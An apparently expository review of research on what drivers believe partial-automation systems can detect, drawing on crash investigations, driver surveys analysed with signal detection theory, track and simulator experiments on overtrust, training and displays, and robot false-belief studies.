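On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into comma.ai, which sells a $999 device that owners can add to many cars. The device runs openpilot, open-source software that uses cameras to steer and, on some models, to control speed. Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026) describes five crashes into stopped vehicles, which killed three people and injured 11. The agency's preliminary view is that the software may not adequately detect or respond to stationary or slow vehicles.

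One of the fatal crashes appears to have happened in Louisiana in February 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). A Toyota hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that outside developers had modified. Comma.ai's website warns that stationary vehicles in the lane may affect the performance of its cruise control, and that openpilot limits how hard it brakes.

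Investigators can learn from a published warning what drivers could have known, but not whether they had read it or thought it applied to a modified version. The device also makes a correct mental model harder to form. On some cars openpilot only steers, and the manufacturer's own cruise control still does the braking, according to *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) from the motoring outlet 汽车商业评论. An owner who has watched the new device handle bends well may assume it also detects stopped cars, when the older equipment does that.

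Investigators face a similar problem because a device that was switched on was not necessarily controlling the car, as 汽车商业评论 also points out. The inquiry covers about 30,000 devices, and its findings are preliminary.

### Why case files do not give rates

A single well-documented crash can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. The Philadelphia data show that the sensors could detect a stationary car too late to brake while the monitoring system classed a probably distracted driver as attentive. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need a complete count of the failures and a measure of how often drivers were exposed to the risk.

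The count is incomplete. US manufacturers must report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, but only if they find out about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Tesla, by contrast, listed wireless data from its cars as the source for 83% of its reports.

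This helps explain why Tesla had filed 2,439 reports by December 2025, about 85% of the total, while Ford had filed 35. IMPO's *Tesla Under Investigation After Delays in Reporting Self-Driving Crashes* attributes the imbalance to Tesla's dominance of the market for such systems. The NTSB doubts that differences between the systems fully explain the imbalance, noting that more than half of new 2023 cars from nine other large manufacturers could also steer and control their speed. NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led even Tesla to under-report.

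Exposure is even harder to measure. Miles driven with the system on would be a partial measure, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for them by driving mode. But the risk of hitting a stopped car also depends on how often drivers encounter one, at what speed and in what light. Espeland (2026) accordingly presented NHTSA's figures on 1,493 crashes of more highly automated vehicles as descriptive statistics and made no safety claims.

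Comparisons between similar cars give better evidence about crash rates. A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, compared Nissan and BMW models from 2013 to 2019 that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. According to the NTSB, the study did not find a lower crash rate in the cars with Level 2.

Crash files are even less useful for estimating how common a mistaken belief is, because they omit drivers who wrongly trusted the car but never met a stopped vehicle, as well as those who held the same belief but braked in time. Suppose investigators found that eight in ten drivers who had crashed expected the car to stop. If eight in ten drivers who had not crashed expected the same, the finding would give no reason to think the belief raised the risk of crashing.

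## Surveys and interviews with drivers and clinicians

Surveys also reach drivers who have never crashed, and researchers can ask them directly what they think the car detects. How much the answers reveal depends on the wording of the questions and on the scoring.

### Questions about detection and questions about controls

A driver may know how to set the following distance but not know whether the car can detect a motorcycle. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) roughly separated these two kinds of knowledge. They followed 37 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The test had 20 true-or-false statements and three road scenarios. Eight questions covered functions, such as whether the system holds the set speed or steers, and 15 covered limitations, many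 of which concern detection.

At the start, the new owners averaged 89.5% on true-or-false statements about functions but only 57.5% on those about limitations, where guessing would earn about 50%. The statements about detection included one that the system may not correctly detect stopped vehicles in the lane (true) and one that it will correctly detect motorcycles away from the centre of the lane (false). The misunderstandings that the motoring organisation AAA (2022) listed from the study included the belief that the system reacts to stationary objects in the lane. "Reacts" here could mean either detecting an object or braking for it.

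Interviewers can ask drivers to explain their answers. In *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?* Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine Iowa commuters who had each driven a Tesla Model S for a working week. The drivers had learned to operate the car in two training sessions and used Autopilot only on a divided highway. The interviewers asked what the car would do in various situations, most of which the drivers had not encountered.

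Only two of the nine drivers correctly said that none of the car's systems would respond to roundabouts, intersections or red lights. Four thought the car could handle all three, and two did not know. The remaining driver thought it would go round a roundabout and stop at a red light but not respond to an intersection, because there are no markings there to follow.

That driver had a theory about which cue the car uses, as did most of the eight who said that drivers should not use the system on icy roads, mainly because it would be unable to see the lane markings. Their conclusion was right, but a driver who believes it only for that reason may see no problem with using the system on an icy road where the markings are visible. The ninth driver thought the car could probably detect ice and switch off its steering. In another interview study, *Some Characteristics of Mental Models of Advanced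 Driver Assistance Systems*, some drivers saw a deliberate purpose in features that the designers had probably chosen arbitrarily.

Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that nine people are too few to estimate how common any of these beliefs is. All nine owned cars with adaptive cruise control, so they may have understood the Tesla better than a typical new user would.

### Drivers who do not know which systems they have

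Some drivers are wrong about which assistance features their car has. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delft University of Technology survey of 1,487 US owners of cars from model year 2021 or later. According to a Consumer Reports catalogue, every car in the sample came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance, which steers to keep the car in its lane. Yet 17.1% of the owners said their car did not have adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it did not have lane keeping assistance.

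The owners made more mistakes about lane keeping than about cruise control, but more of them were very or fully confident of their answer about lane keeping (77.5%, compared with 73.4%). Confident owners who were wrong were less likely than those who were right to say that they had used the system or that a dealer had explained it. Owners of newer cars were more often right. The share who knew that their car had lane keeping rose from about 61% for 2021 models to over 90% for 2025 models.

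These questions tested whether drivers knew which systems their car had, not whether they knew what those systems detect. Every car had both systems, so "yes" was always the correct answer. The survey therefore could not identify drivers who believe their car has a system it lacks, and a driver who said yes to every question would have seemed perfectly informed.

### Why a percentage score rewards saying yes

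The same problem affects surveys that mix true and false statements, if most of the statements are true. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, surveyed 287 owners in China whose cars could steer and control speed, and on motorways could also change lanes and follow a navigation route. About half owned a Tesla. The owners rated 49 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), 23 of which came with photos or videos.

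The researchers gave full marks for a 6 on a true statement or a 1 on a false one, and deducted a fifth of a mark for each step away from that answer. The average scores out of 100 were:

| Type of statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Functions of adaptive cruise control | 68.4 |
| Limitations of the systems | 62.2 |
| Functions of lane centring | 56.2 |
| Newer functions, such as changing lanes and recognising traffic lights | 56.0 |
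| All 49 statements | 60.4 |

Only 27 respondents (9%) had a relatively strong understanding of both cruise control and lane centring. The categories do not separate detection from control. Recognising a traffic light is detection, for example, while changing lanes also involves deciding and steering. The right answers can also change quickly. A belief about traffic lights that was wrong for the Tesla in Iowa may be right for a newer car.

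The overall score of 60.4 is hard to interpret because it combines what drivers know with how sure they are and how readily they agree. Of the 49 statements, 34 were true, so someone who strongly agreed with all of them would have scored 69, above the average respondent. Someone who judged every statement correctly but hesitantly, answering 4 to the true ones and 3 to the false ones, would have scored only 60.

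Signal detection theory separates knowledge from the readiness to say yes. It assumes that each statement seems plausible to the driver to some degree, that true statements seem more plausible on average, and that the driver says yes to any statement above a certain threshold. Two figures then describe the driver:

- d-prime (*d′*) measures how far apart the true and false statements are in the driver's mind. It equals *z*(H) − *z*(F), where H is the share of true statements that the driver accepts and F is the share of false ones. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.
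- The criterion (*c*) measures where the driver sets the threshold. It equals −½[*z*(H) + *z*(F)]. A negative value means that the driver leans towards yes.

In an invented example, two drivers respond to 100 statements of the form "the system can detect this", of which 70 are true and 30 are false.

| | Generous driver | Cautious driver |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts true statements | 63 of 70 (90%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
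| Accepts false statements | 24 of 30 (80%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Percentage correct | 69% | 66% |
| *d′* | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| *c* | −1.06 | 0.29 |

The generous driver has the higher percentage score but is much worse at telling the car's real abilities from imaginary ones. She would expect the car to detect 24 kinds of thing that it misses, while the cautious driver would expect it to detect only six. If half of the statements were false and both drivers accepted the same shares of true and false statements as before, she would score 55% and he would score 70%. Their *d′* and *c* would not change, so these two measures are easier to compare between surveys.

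### Owners lean towards "it can"

DeGuzman and Donmez (2021), in *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, used this method to compare 102 owners of cars with adaptive cruise control or lane keeping with 262 drivers who had never used either. The participants, from the United States and Canada, answered 51 questions about cruise control and 38 about lane keeping. They recoded each item as a claim that the system has some ability, so drivers who tended to answer yes were crediting the system with more abilities.

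DeGuzman and Donmez found that owners knew no more than non-owners. They measured knowledge with a statistic related to *d′* that also uses confidence ratings. It can be interpreted as the probability that a driver gives a randomly chosen true claim a more confident yes than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. For cruise control, owners scored 0.62 and non-owners 0.59, a difference that was not statistically significant. For lane keeping, both groups scored 0.64.

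The groups did differ in their criterion. For cruise control it averaged −0.10 among owners and 0.10 among non-owners, so owners leaned towards saying the system could do things and non-owners towards saying it could not. For lane keeping, both groups leaned towards saying the system could, owners more strongly. The differences are small compared with the variation within each group. They also do not show that ownership causes the bias, because people who think highly of driver assistance may be more likely to buy it.

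Participants also got 39 to 45% of the questions wrong where an error meant overrating the system, but under 25% where it meant underrating it. They were fairly sure of their wrong answers, with average confidence between 4.5 and 5.6 out of 7. Most knew that dirty or blocked sensors cause trouble, but many did not know the other limitations of cruise control. Over a third thought that lane keeping would steer to avoid a collision, which is a mistake about what the system does rather than what it detects.

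Many participants also thought that lane keeping would have no difficulty with glare, although it relies on cameras. A general tendency to overestimate the system's abilities explains this mistake better than belief projection does, because glare also impairs human sight, and drivers who projected their own sight onto the car should have expected a problem.

The criterion means something different in the Chinese survey, where agreeing with a statement could mean crediting the system with a function or accepting that it has a limitation, such as difficulty in construction zones. In Huang, Yan and He's reanalysis of the 287 responses, *Assessing Drivers' Mental Model of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Using Signal Detection Theory*, the criterion therefore measured a tendency to agree with both kinds of statement.

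Their analysis casts doubt on another of the survey's results. Drivers who called themselves familiar with driver assistance had scored higher, which suggested that a single question about familiarity might roughly measure knowledge. But when the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no, familiarity predicted the criterion and not *d′*. Familiar drivers agreed more readily, and since most statements were true, that alone would have raised their scores.

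### Whether experience corrects the errors

Carney and colleagues tested the same new owners six times over about six months, so their study is better evidence about learning than a comparison of owners with non-owners.

| Average | Week 1 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on functions | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Score on limitations | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Overall score | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| Confidence in answers | 70.6% | 84.1% |

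The owners became significantly more confident in their answers (p < 0.001), but the rise in their overall score could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The percentages for confidence and knowledge can't be compared directly, because an owner with no confidence in any answer would still get 25% for confidence.

At the end of the study, 12 of the 37 owners had weak knowledge and high confidence. Their average score had fallen by 3.6 points since the first test, while their confidence had risen by 18.5. The fall may be partly an artefact, because the researchers grouped people by their final scores, so anyone who happened to do badly on the last test was more likely to be placed in a weak group. The number of confident but mistaken owners is still worrying, although the sample is so small that it gives only a rough idea of how common such drivers are.

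*Longer-term exposure vs training* (Carney, Gaspar and Horrey, 2022) found that after six months, the owners still knew less about the system than a group in an earlier study who had received a short but extensive introduction to it. The owners knew more than a group who had received only basic instruction.

Progress is slow partly because drivers seldom meet the situations that would correct them. DeGuzman and Donmez cite a survey of Tesla Autopilot users, published in 2016, in which 62% had experienced unexpected behaviour but only 14% had experienced it more than once. They also cite research by Beggiato and colleagues (2015) in which drivers forgot limitations they had read about in the manual but never encountered. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a driver learned nothing about stationary cars from hundreds of successes with moving ones.

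Encountering failures seems to help drivers understand a system. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) describes a 2023 simulator study in which one group of drivers encountered only routine events over four weekly sessions, while another also encountered rare ones. ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* reports that the second group ended with a better understanding of adaptive cruise control.

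Trust can grow without any such learning. Among the Chinese drivers who had used their systems for less than a month, those with a middling level of knowledge trusted the systems most. Among those with more than a year's experience, trust was similar at every level of knowledge. DeGuzman and Donmez similarly found that non-owners who knew more trusted the systems less, but that owners' trust was unrelated to their knowledge. Drivers in both surveys were questioned only once, so the results cannot show that any individual's trust changed.

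### What self-report leaves out

A driver's answers do not show what she will do on the road. In Carney and colleagues' study, 27 of the owners also drove in a simulator, and their scores did not predict how quickly they responded when cruise control failed to handle a situation. DeGuzman and Donmez asked drivers how likely they were to do other things while using the systems. This measured intended rather than actual reliance, and people may not know or admit how often they look at their phones.

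Questionnaires can also create the beliefs they measure. A driver who has never thought about glare has to form an opinion when a question mentions it. DeGuzman and Donmez allowed people to answer "I don't know", while the six-point scale in the Chinese survey made everyone lean one way or the other.

Researchers also need to know the correct answers to their survey questions. DeGuzman and Donmez checked owners' responses against the manual for each car, but also treated common problems, such as difficulty detecting stopped vehicles, as limitations even where the manual left them out. Ford's manual, for example, omits the speed above which cruise control ignores stationary vehicles, so a survey based only on that manual could not have asked about it.

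In an early survey of 370 owners of cars with adaptive cruise control, NHTSA reported that 72% were unaware of manufacturers' warnings about the system's limitations. Later papers, including DeGuzman and Donmez's and the Chinese survey, cite the figure as the share of owners unaware of the limitations themselves. This changes its meaning, because an owner who has never seen a warning may have discovered the limitation while driving.

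Finally, respondents may not be typical. The Chinese researchers recruited through car forums and owners' groups on social media, and 262 of their 287 respondents were men. Their figure of 9% with a strong understanding is therefore a poor estimate for drivers in general.

### What pathologists wanted to know

Clinicians who use diagnostic AI face a similar problem, but they can usefully compare the AI with the colleagues they ask for second opinions. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer diagnosis. As well as the reasons for particular predictions, the pathologists wanted general information at the outset, including the system's known strengths and limitations, its point of view and what its developers had designed it to optimise.

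They used "point of view" to mean something like a colleague's diagnostic standards. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade tumours severely can allow for this when they disagree. If she doesn't know how severely an AI assistant grades, she cannot tell whether its higher grade means that it has detected something she missed or that it applies a stricter standard to the same tissue.

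A saliency map would not settle this question, because it could highlight the same tissue in either case. It also would not show her which kinds of tissue the system handles badly. The interviews therefore suggest that explanations of single predictions answer only some of clinicians' questions. They do not show whether general information would have made the pathologists' beliefs more accurate, because Cai and colleagues studied what the pathologists wanted to know, not how well they could predict the system's errors.

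The methods used with drivers could also measure what radiologists believe a program detects. Suppose a program is designed to mark lung nodules on chest scans but not rib fractures. A radiologist who thinks it covers both may take an unmarked scan as evidence that the ribs are intact. Researchers could give radiologists a list of findings, only some of which the program is designed to detect, and ask which ones it would mark. They could then use *d′* and *c* to distinguish radiologists who know the program's scope from those who assume it covers everything they would look for themselves.

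## Driving experiments on expectations, training and displays

Surveys can show what drivers believe about a car, but not what they will do when it fails. Experimenters can test this by choosing what to tell each driver, letting her use the system for a while and then putting an obstacle in her lane. In a series of experiments in Sweden, more than a quarter of the drivers who faced an obstacle that the car ignored hit it, and nearly all of those who crashed were looking at the road.

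### A stationary obstacle after half an hour

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, report three experiments with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on driving automation or as a test driver. On a test track near Gothenburg, each participant supervised a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed another XC90, which a robot drove at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic, and the automation drove almost without fault.

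After 30 minutes the lead car swerved around a stationary obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. Drivers could first see it about 11 seconds before reaching it, as they came over a crest. The lead car then hid it until about three seconds before impact, when it was roughly 60 metres away. (The 2018 paper gives this distance as 20 metres, but a car at 70 km/h covers about 58 metres in three seconds.) A driver who took one second to react could still have stopped by braking at 4.7 m/s², less than the 5.5 m/s² the car itself used in the first experiment. Most of those who avoided the obstacle steered around it.

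In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car could drive itself for the whole journey, but asked them to supervise it. The car braked for an obstacle by itself, so nobody could hit it. Only one driver took hold of the wheel and steered before the braking began. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, one of them for 39.6 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

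In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The 16 drivers in the second experiment read a two-page manual, which explained that the car's sensors had limits and that drivers had to supervise the car as closely as in normal driving. If they looked away from the road for more than 3.4 seconds, a message on the instrument display reminded them to watch it.

The 60 drivers in the third experiment also received reminders. Most of them attended a half-hour class between one day and two weeks before the drive, and six took the training on the day itself. They learned that the car did not detect objects on the road, and the instructors explained a scenario in which the driver had to brake or steer around an undetected obstacle. Half of these drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

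| Instruction | Obstacle | Hands on wheel required | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Garbage bag | No | 5 of 16 |
| Half-hour class | Garbage bag | No | 4 of 15 |
| Half-hour class | Inflatable car | No | 3 of 15 |
| Half-hour class | Garbage bag | Yes | 4 of 15 |
| Half-hour class | Inflatable car | Yes | 5 of 15 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed (28%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 39%). The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to reveal anything but a large effect.

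Some drivers crashed despite detailed instruction, but the experiments did not measure how much the instruction helped. That would have required a group that received no instruction and faced an obstacle for which the car did not brake. The researchers also did not report testing what drivers remembered from the class. A driver who crashed may have forgotten the warning, doubted it or failed to connect it with the obstacle ahead. The published outline of the class mentions potholes, high kerbs and "objects on road", but not stopped cars, so a driver could have accepted everything in it and still expected the car to brake for another vehicle.

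### Expectation or inattention

Drivers who had not acted most often said afterwards that they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to intervene. One recalled thinking, "no it might handle this". Another had expected the car to brake because it had been braking for the lead car all along. This driver made the same inference as the imaginary owner who puts moving and stationary cars in one class.

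*Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) describes a similar pattern in a 2012 simulator experiment by Itoh. Some drivers expected adaptive cruise control to slow down for a car that had already stopped. Itoh suggested that they had concluded this from repeatedly watching the system respond to cars that were coming to a stop.

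The timing of drivers' actions supports their explanations, although those explanations may be rationalisations. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos of the 76 drivers and noted when each first looked surprised, took hold of the wheel and began to steer. They then compared drivers who had reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle with those who had reported low trust.

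| Median time before reaching the obstacle | Low trust (26 drivers) | High trust (46 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.3 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel, if not there already | 2.4 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Start of steering | 1.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Number who crashed | 0 | 21 |

Both groups noticed something unusual at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers acted later. If they had failed to see the obstacle, they should have shown surprise later too. Pipkorn and colleagues interpret the delay in terms of predictive processing, arguing that drivers who expect the car to brake will tolerate more looming before they act themselves. In an earlier analysis they cite, 95% of the drivers who crashed had expected the automation to act.

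Inattention still played some part. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had glanced away from the road during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. In another analysis of the same drivers, 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. High trust may therefore have contributed to crashes both by making drivers watch the road less and by making them wait longer once they saw the obstacle.

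Some drivers may also have looked at the obstacle without noticing it. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not perceived it until the lead car swerved, although their eyes had been on the road ahead when it first came into view. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who did not crash, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Victor and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test the expectation interpretation against alternatives such as inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

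Another weakness of the trust ratings is that drivers gave them after the event. Drivers who had just hit the obstacle may have explained the collision to themselves by concluding that they must have trusted the car. The setting could also have encouraged people to wait longer before braking than they would have on a real motorway. They knew they were in a study, two experimenters sat behind them, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous.

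Neither Victor and colleagues nor Pipkorn and colleagues had a group that drove without automation. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compares manual driving with hands-off Level 2 automation, using other hazards, including pedestrians. With automation, drivers made their first manoeuvre significantly later and had less time left before a collision. Automation also had an isolated effect on when they first looked at a hazard, which the researchers suspect was due to chance. Automation thus seems to delay action more than it delays looking, as in the Swedish experiments.

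### Hands on the wheel

If drivers wait because they expect the car to act, making them hold the wheel should not help much. It did not help in the third experiment, in which 9 of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who could take their hands off. The requirement did not lead to earlier steering either. The median driver who had to hold the wheel began to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds for the median driver who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

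This result applies to a stationary obstacle in the lane. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that a driver holding the wheel could counter an abrupt steering error by reflex and is less free to pick up a phone. They also cite a 2017 experiment in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands on the wheel, and were then better at correcting a car that drifted out of its lane.

In the second Swedish experiment, the car also drifted slowly into the next lane, 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared. If the driver did nothing, the car returned after 8 to 18 seconds. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Five drivers later hit the bag, even though the drift had shown that the automation was fallible. The drivers who waited had seen the car correct its own mistake, which may have confirmed their trust. Even those who took over could have learned only that the steering was unreliable,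 not how well the car detected obstacles.

### Training that contradicted the car

Russell and colleagues separated what drivers had heard about a car from what it could do. They recruited 96 people in Virginia to drive a modified Infiniti Q50 whose steering assistance had two versions. The better version kept the car centred in its lane and handled most curves. The worse version could not get through curves without help, and a disturbance added to its lane signal made the car wander between the lane markings.

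Before the drive, half of the participants were told in a presentation that they would probably need to intervene, and the other half that they might need to in rare circumstances. The researchers paired each message with each version of the steering, so the training was accurate for half of the drivers and wrong for the rest. All of them drove for about 45 minutes on public roads before moving to a test track.

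On public roads, the odds that a driver had her hands off the wheel most of the time were 3.1 times as high after the optimistic training as after the cautious training, whichever version of the steering she was using. Because this is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, if 20% of drivers took their hands off after the cautious training, for example, about 44% would do so after the optimistic one. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 9.3, and the number of video samples in which drivers never let go of the wheel was almost the same after both kinds of training. The difference is still notable because drivers could feel for themselves how well the car steered.

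Training had a less consistent effect on where people looked. On public roads, it made no difference. On the track, drivers with the better steering spent 6.4 percentage points more of their time looking away from the road if they had received the optimistic training. With the worse steering, the training had no significant effect.

Midway through the track session, each driver faced one of two surprise events. For half of them, a safety driver in the back seat used a concealed steering wheel to move the car over the right-hand lane marking. For the others, the vehicle directly ahead swerved away and revealed a car that had braked from 40 to 20 mph. Neither the training nor the quality of the steering affected how quickly drivers resolved these events.

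Several drivers who met the slower car did not brake, and said they wanted to "see what the car would do". They behaved much like the high-trust drivers in Sweden, but here waiting was reasonable because adaptive cruise control could slow down for a moving vehicle. An observer who knew only whether the drivers braked could not have told whether their expectations were correct.

After the surprise, drivers became more careful. The odds of having their hands off the wheel fell by half, and in trials where they could watch a video, the share of time they spent looking away from the road fell by eight percentage points. Their stated trust in the steering did not fall significantly, and it rose over the whole session. An experimenter using only the trust questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour. For drivers who had met the slower car, though, being more careful was consistent with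 still trusting the steering, because it had not failed.

The Virginia experiment concerned expectations about steering. Its training mentioned that worn lane markings could cause problems, but every driver had the same cruise control, and the researchers did not test what the drivers thought the car could detect. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a description can change drivers' behaviour than that it can correct their beliefs about what the car perceives.

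A product's name or reputation can also serve as a description of what it does. According to NOLN's *IIHS Report*, a trade-press article, 6% of people surveyed by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety thought it would be acceptable to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for other systems. Substantially more people also thought it was safe to read a book or text with Autopilot than with other systems. These answers are about what a driver may do rather than which objects the car detects, so they fit the idea that a name raises expectations in general.

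Drivers may take some time to unlearn a bad description. Russell and colleagues summarise a 2013 simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems, who gave drivers either a correct description of cruise control, an idealised one that left out its possible failures, or one that included problems that did not exist. As drivers used the system, their beliefs moved towards its real behaviour, but the first description had a lasting effect on trust. Drivers can learn that a supposed problem never occurs by using the car, but they have to encounter a problem that nobody mentioned to discover it.

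### When knowledge did make drivers faster

Results from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's 2020 simulator study are more favourable to instruction. One group had received detailed information about adaptive cruise control and the other only the basics, and the first group knew far more about the system. The system then failed to respond to a work zone, a slow motorcycle and a vehicle positioned off-centre in the lane. The better-informed drivers were more likely than the others to switch the system off for the motorcycle, but not in the other two situations. In all three, however, the better-informed drivers who switched it off did so sooner and stayed further from the obstacle than the less-informed drivers who did. There were few collisions, and most involved less-informed drivers.

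One explanation is that instruction simply made people readier to intervene. The better-informed drivers were also more likely to switch the system off unnecessarily, when it was already slowing for a vehicle ahead. But they intervened faster than the others only when the system failed, which suggests that they had learned something about when it fails as well as becoming more cautious.

Knowledge seems to have helped more in the simulator than in Sweden, but several differences between the experiments could account for this. The drivers in the simulator learned about the limitations in the same session as their drive, while most of those in Sweden had attended their class at least a day earlier. The simulated system controlled only speed, so drivers were still steering when something went wrong. They also met several unusual situations and had reason to expect more after the first, whereas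 the Swedish drivers had half an hour of nearly perfect automation before the obstacle appeared.

The result also differs from that of Carney and colleagues, who found that the knowledge scores of 27 owners did not predict how quickly they responded in a simulator. The AAA Foundation created a large gap in knowledge between two groups, which makes an effect easier to detect, but the groups may have differed in more than instruction.

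Participants in an experiment complete training because the researchers ask them to, but people who buy a new car can leave the manual unread, so even an effective course may not help them. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) asked a group of experts how to get drivers to engage with training on partial automation. It had prepared four options: a booklet, a video on the car's central screen, a demonstration by a person in the car, and interactive lessons during a drive. It then ran an on-road experiment to find out how drivers engaged with the materials available to them.

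Interactive lessons let drivers compare an explanation with what the car is doing at that moment. Encountering a rare situation can also teach drivers about a system's limits, as in the Foundation's 2023 simulator study that ITS Digest reported. But an instructor cannot safely park a car in a motorway lane for a demonstration, so drivers would have to learn about the most dangerous limitations from a simulator, a test track or a description.

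### Displays of mode and responsibility

Carmakers could instead tell drivers what they need to know when they need it. A display may show which mode the car is in, what the driver is responsible for, or what the sensors have detected. These address different mistakes, since a driver who knows that Level 2 automation is active may still be wrong about whether it has detected the stopped car ahead.

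*Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) investigated whether a clearer display of mode and responsibility would prevent errors. In September 2022, 16 people drove a Volvo XC90 on a public highway near Gothenburg, using both Level 2 automation and a simulated Level 3 system, which lets the driver stop supervising until the car prompts her to take over. In the simulated mode, a person hidden in the back drove the car. All participants had received an explanation of both systems and had experience with a car that had adaptive cruise control.

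Each participant used two displays. One was a sparse design that had led to misunderstandings in earlier research. The other, which the researchers developed for this study, had more explicit cues about what the system could do and what the driver had to do. Participants made mistakes with both, including failing to take a necessary action, taking a wrong one and confusing the two modes. Novakazi and colleagues attribute many of these errors to participants' preconceptions.

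Novakazi and colleagues observed mistakes in use and interviewed drivers about their understanding of capabilities and responsibilities, so their evidence goes beyond preference. The study did not compare how well the two displays worked, and 16 people would have been too few to do so. The new display may have reduced errors without eliminating them. Because the displays did not show individual detections, the study cannot establish whether a driver would notice that the car had missed something.

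### Displays of what the car detects

In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's position in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class with its Level 2 system active. People saw either a simple or a complex version of the instrument display, and half received an introduction to the display first. After each video, participants answered questions about what the system had been doing.

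The introduction helped people recognise when lane centring was temporarily inactive and understand why. But neither the introduction nor the choice of display helped them recognise that cruise control had not yet detected a vehicle ahead, or understand why. Neither affected how well people recognised that the system had detected a vehicle, though there was little room for improvement. According to NOLN, almost everyone understood when the car had detected another vehicle, while most participants, trained or not, struggled when one was still out of range.

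People recognised the system's detections but not its misses, which resembles high sensitivity with low specificity in the terms introduced earlier. The comparison is loose because the participants were interpreting a display rather than predicting an output. They were also watching videos, so the study measured what they knew and not how they would have driven. Mueller and colleagues conclude that basic training helps people notice messages that may require them to act, but not changes in information that is always on the display.

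Part of the difficulty may be that displays usually show nothing for a missed object. If a car shows an icon for each vehicle it has detected, the driver has to compare the icons with the road, notice that one is missing, and work out why. The same missing icon might mean that the vehicle is still too far away and the car will respond in time, so she can wait, or that the car will never respond, so she has to brake.

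If the windscreen display outlined each detected object, a driver looking at an obstacle without an outline could more easily notice that the car had missed it. To find out whether such an overlay corrects mistaken beliefs, researchers would have to ask drivers which objects the car had missed. Drivers might like the overlay, or trust the car more because of it, without getting any better at identifying the missed objects.

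The timing in the Swedish experiments would have made it hard for even a good overlay to help. For most of the approach, the overlay would have correctly outlined the lead car while the obstacle was hidden behind it. The obstacle came fully into view about 2.5 seconds before impact, and the median low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before impact. To react as early, a high-trust driver would have had to notice the missing outline, understand it and start steering within about 0.6 seconds. She would have had a better chance at the crest, where the obstacle was visible for about three seconds. But it was then about 200 metres away, and she could easily have assumed that it was still beyond the system's range.

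## Experiments on what people think a robot can see

Robot experiments can measure people's expectations more directly than studies of late braking, in which researchers have to infer from the timing what the driver expected her car to do. The experimenter controls what the robot can sense, stages an event it may or may not register, and records what people expect it to do next.

### The false-belief task

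Developmental psychologists created the method to study children. In a typical version, a character watches someone put a ball in a basket and then leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the ball to a box, and the child has to predict where the character will look. To answer "in the basket", the child must keep track of what the character has seen and recognize that she believes something the child knows is false.

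Thellman and Ziemke adapted the task to robots in four experiments with 155 participants, published in 2020. They showed people videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, with two baskets in front of it. The experimenter put a ball in one basket, drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. When asked where the ball was, the robot pointed with one arm. An eye tracker recorded which arm participants glanced at before the robot moved. A glance at the arm on the same side as the first basket implied that the participant thought the robot had not seen the ball being moved.

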